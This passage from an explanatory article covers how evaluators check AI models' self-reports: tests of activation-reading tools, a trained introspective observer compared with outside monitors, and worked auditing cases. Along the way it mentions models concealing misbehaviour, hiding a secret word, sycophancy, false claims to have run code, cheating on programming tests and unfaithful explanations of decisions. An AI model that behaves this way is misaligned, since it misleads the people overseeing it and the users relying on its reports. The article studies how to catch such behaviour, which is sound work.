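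Evaluators more often use tools that only read activations, and the evidence for those is much weaker. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help an outside observer predict the effect of a prompt edit. The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a claim that a specific edit would change a behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

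- An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The observer chose part of the transcript and asked a question about it.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of the activation at each chosen token. Its training rewards descriptions from which a second network can reconstruct the activation.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation into features, each with a short label. The observer saw the 15 strongest at each token.

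None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone, for either Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-27B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers adjusted the prompts by hand and had Claude Fable 5 optimise them overnight, but still found no benefit. They had helped develop two of the three tools, so they had little reason to want this result.

The observer did use the tools' outputs. For Gemma's mistake about randomNum, the natural-language autoencoder described a random integer "between min and max", which pointed towards the misleading parameter names. But other outputs missed the cause or misled the observer, which offset the gains. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the observer could already see in the transcript, but almost never connected the two. The autoencoder explicitly described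 the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

The same kinds of tools helped in earlier studies of models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something, such as a secret word. The word stands out because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt. In ordinary conversations, the cause of a behaviour is usually already in the prompt. Ferrara's probes worked so well because Ferrara altered the activations directly and left no trace in the prompt, so a probe could find information that a reader of the text didn't have.

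Karvonen and colleagues call their test a proxy, because anyone who can sample from the model could run the edit and wouldn't need a prediction. Most of the behaviours they tested were fairly simple. Developers' *system cards*, the reports they publish with new models, cover more sophisticated behaviour and often include claims about what a model believed, such as that it "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". The tools might do better on such behaviour. But Karvonen and colleagues note that these claims are often implicitly causal, and advise treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive until an intervention has tested them.

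Researchers might also use the tools to generate hypotheses that they can test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases where the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle whether the tools are useful for this, but they show why researchers need to compare a tool's discoveries with what a good reader would have guessed.

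Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation interventions from this comparison because an observer who could change the prompt or the activations could obtain the answer, or something close to it, instead of predicting it. The result is therefore an argument against relying on readings. If anything, it favours interventions, including the ordinary prompt edits that supplied all the correct answers.

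Bai's *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (2026) found that reading tools also disagree with each other. When Qwen2.5-7B processed prompts from standard tests, it reported that it was being evaluated much more often than an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder detected this. Both tools detected it less than 5% of the time. The oracle sometimes based its answer on the placeholder symbols used to feed it the activations. With other models, the oracle did better than self-report in one case and worse in another. Bai also found that 39.2% of the predictions about upcoming stories extracted from the autoencoder's descriptions were wrong. An evaluator who treated either tool as the reference point could mark true self-reports as false.

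### A trained observer that shares the model's weights

*Introspective Interpretability* describes a trade-off between methods that are faithful to a model's mechanism and methods that ordinary users can apply at scale. Belinda Li hopes that training models to explain themselves will offer both advantages. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested a version of this idea by giving Qwen3.6-27B an observer role that answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The researchers trained the observer on questions with answers derived from the assistant's sampled responses or from hidden instructions. Further training kept the assistant close to its original behaviour.

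They then compared methods on five kinds of misbehaviour that the training had not targeted, including sycophancy, false claims to have run code and cheating on programming tests. The table shows how well each method distinguished cases with the behaviour from those without it.

| Who answered the question | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer role in the same model | 0.907 |
| Assistant with the same training, asked about itself | 0.877 |
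| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| Outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

An activation oracle again did no better than a reader of the transcript. But the trained observer did better than both, which suggests that training can make a model's answers about itself more useful than outside monitoring.

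The researchers attribute part of the advantage to privileged access, because two larger models trained on the same data did much worse. But both of those models also did worse than an outside model with no such training, so they may have been poor monitors. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on predictions about prompt edits, training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. A model very similar to Qwen3.6-27B would be a better comparison than the two larger models.

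The observer also had almost no lead when it reasoned before giving a probability, with an AUROC of 0.823, roughly the same as an outside monitor's. The test for cheating had only 40 cases. The observer's answers are still self-reports in the broad sense, because the same weights produce them, so an evaluator has to keep checking a sample against records and experiments. The method also requires permission to train the model, which most outside evaluators of closed systems don't have.

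### When to stop checking

An evaluator should start with the cheapest check that could refute the claim, and continue only if the remaining doubt would change a decision. In practice, this means:

1. Write down the claim and the decision that depends on it.
2. List the checks that could show the claim to be false, with the cost of each.
3. Run the cheapest useful one, and stop if it refutes the claim.
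4. If the claim survives, ask whether any plausible result of the next check would change the decision. If not, stop and record what remains untested.

A cheap check isn't useful if it has little chance of refuting the claim, so the order should depend on both cost and the chance of refutation. Suppose a model reports, "I read the style guide and it shaped my edits." Checking the log takes 5 minutes and refutes 20% of such reports. A prompt edit takes 120 minutes and refutes 30%. If the two results are independent, the expected time is

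log first: 5 + 0.8 × 120 = 101 minutes

edit first: 120 + 0.7 × 5 = 123.5 minutes

In general, the first check should be the one with the highest chance of refuting the report relative to the effort it takes. Activation interventions usually come late for this reason. Under the invented figures, a two-week intervention experiment would be a poor way to start even if it refuted half of all such reports.

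Whether to continue is a separate question. A further check is worth its cost, c, if

q × L > c

where q is the chance that its result would change the decision and L is the loss that a changed decision would avoid. With a 5% chance of avoiding a loss of $200,000, an evaluator should spend at most $10,000. Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but writing down a rough q often reveals that it is close to zero.

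### A user with a chat window

A tenant uploads a 60-page lease and asks whether it has a penalty for leaving early. The assistant says there is no penalty and that it has read the whole document.

The tenant can ask what a clause on page 52 says, then compare the answer with the page. They can also ask about a clause that isn't in the lease. Both checks take a couple of minutes, and a wrong answer to either question is a good reason to distrust the model's report. Correct answers show that the model probably received page 52, but not that it received every page.

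Suppose the tenant had also mentioned that the landlord promised there was no penalty, and the assistant denied that this remark affected its answer. The tenant can turn off any memory feature and ask the question in ten new conversations, five with the remark and five without. If the assistant answers "no penalty" in all five conversations with the remark and in none without it, the remark almost certainly mattered. A split that extreme, in either direction, would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. But a split at least as uneven as four against one would occur by chance about 21% of the time, so this test can detect only very large effects.

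The tenant probably shouldn't run ten new conversations. Their decision depends on the lease, not on the assistant's reasons, and searching the document for "termination" is quicker.

### An auditor with a programming interface

An insurer uses a closed model to choose which claims to investigate, and the model's explanations state that the claimant's postcode did not affect its choices. An outside auditor can send prompts to the model and has the insurer's full records.

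The auditor first checks whether the prompts contain postcodes. If they do, the auditor runs 1,000 claim files twice each, once with a postcode from a rich area and once with one from a poor area, changing the town and street to match. The model recommends investigation in 30% of cases with the rich postcode and 36% with the poor one. The difference is 6 ± 4 percentage points if the two sets are treated as independent, which is usually cautious when the same files appear in both. The reports are therefore false as a general description of the model's behaviour. The auditor can stop there, because examining the activations might explain how the model uses addresses but wouldn't make the reports true.

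If the rates had been 30.5% and 30%, the data would still be consistent with an effect of about 4.5 points. Whether that supports the reports depends on the margin the auditor chose in advance. Four times as many files would roughly halve the uncertainty. The auditor should also run a known positive, which here needs no fine-tuning. Adding a sentence that tells the model to give weight to the postcode should produce a clear difference, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the test.

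The auditor can't test a claim that the model never represents the postcode internally. This hardly matters for a decision about equal treatment, because the model affects claimants through its recommendations. The auditor can record the claim as untested or, if someone intends to rely on it, ask the developer for an experiment.

### A developer assessing reported distress

A developer finds that its model often says it is distressed during long conversations with abusive users. The developer can run every check in the table, but has reason to start with the logs, because the system prompt may ask the model to show emotion or a user may have told it that it was suffering. The developer can then replace the abuse with neutral text of the same length, reword the question, and ask another model to predict the distress ratings from the transcript. If the model reports distress just as often after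 neutral text, the abuse isn't causing the reports. If the other model predicts the ratings equally well, the ratings may add no information beyond the transcript.

The developer should next consider what it might do in response to the self-reports. Letting the model end abusive conversations is inexpensive, and a developer could reasonably allow it while the reports remain uncertain, so an activation intervention would be unlikely to change that decision. Retraining the model or withdrawing a product would be far more expensive and could justify weeks of further work first.

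The next check is to read a probe at the end of the last ordinary response, before the question can change the model's state, an approach that Martorell and Bianchi's results support. According to Karvonen and colleagues, developers already used reading tools in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 to study questions without a known answer, including whether models had negative emotions that they didn't express. A developer should also show the transcript to a reader without the tool, to find out how much the tool adds.

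To learn whether the reports depend on the measured state, the developer has to change that state. It can weaken the direction associated with distress during abusive conversations, keeping the activations within the range seen in ordinary use, and compare the effect on the reports with that of a random change that disrupts the output equally. It should also ask the model the same question about the user and about an unrelated passage, because the intervention might affect every judgment about emotion. If only the model's reports about itself change, they depend at least partly on that state, and the developer has some reason to use them as a warning sign in conversations it hasn't examined. If they don't change, the developer shouldn't use them to monitor that state, though they may still depend on another one.
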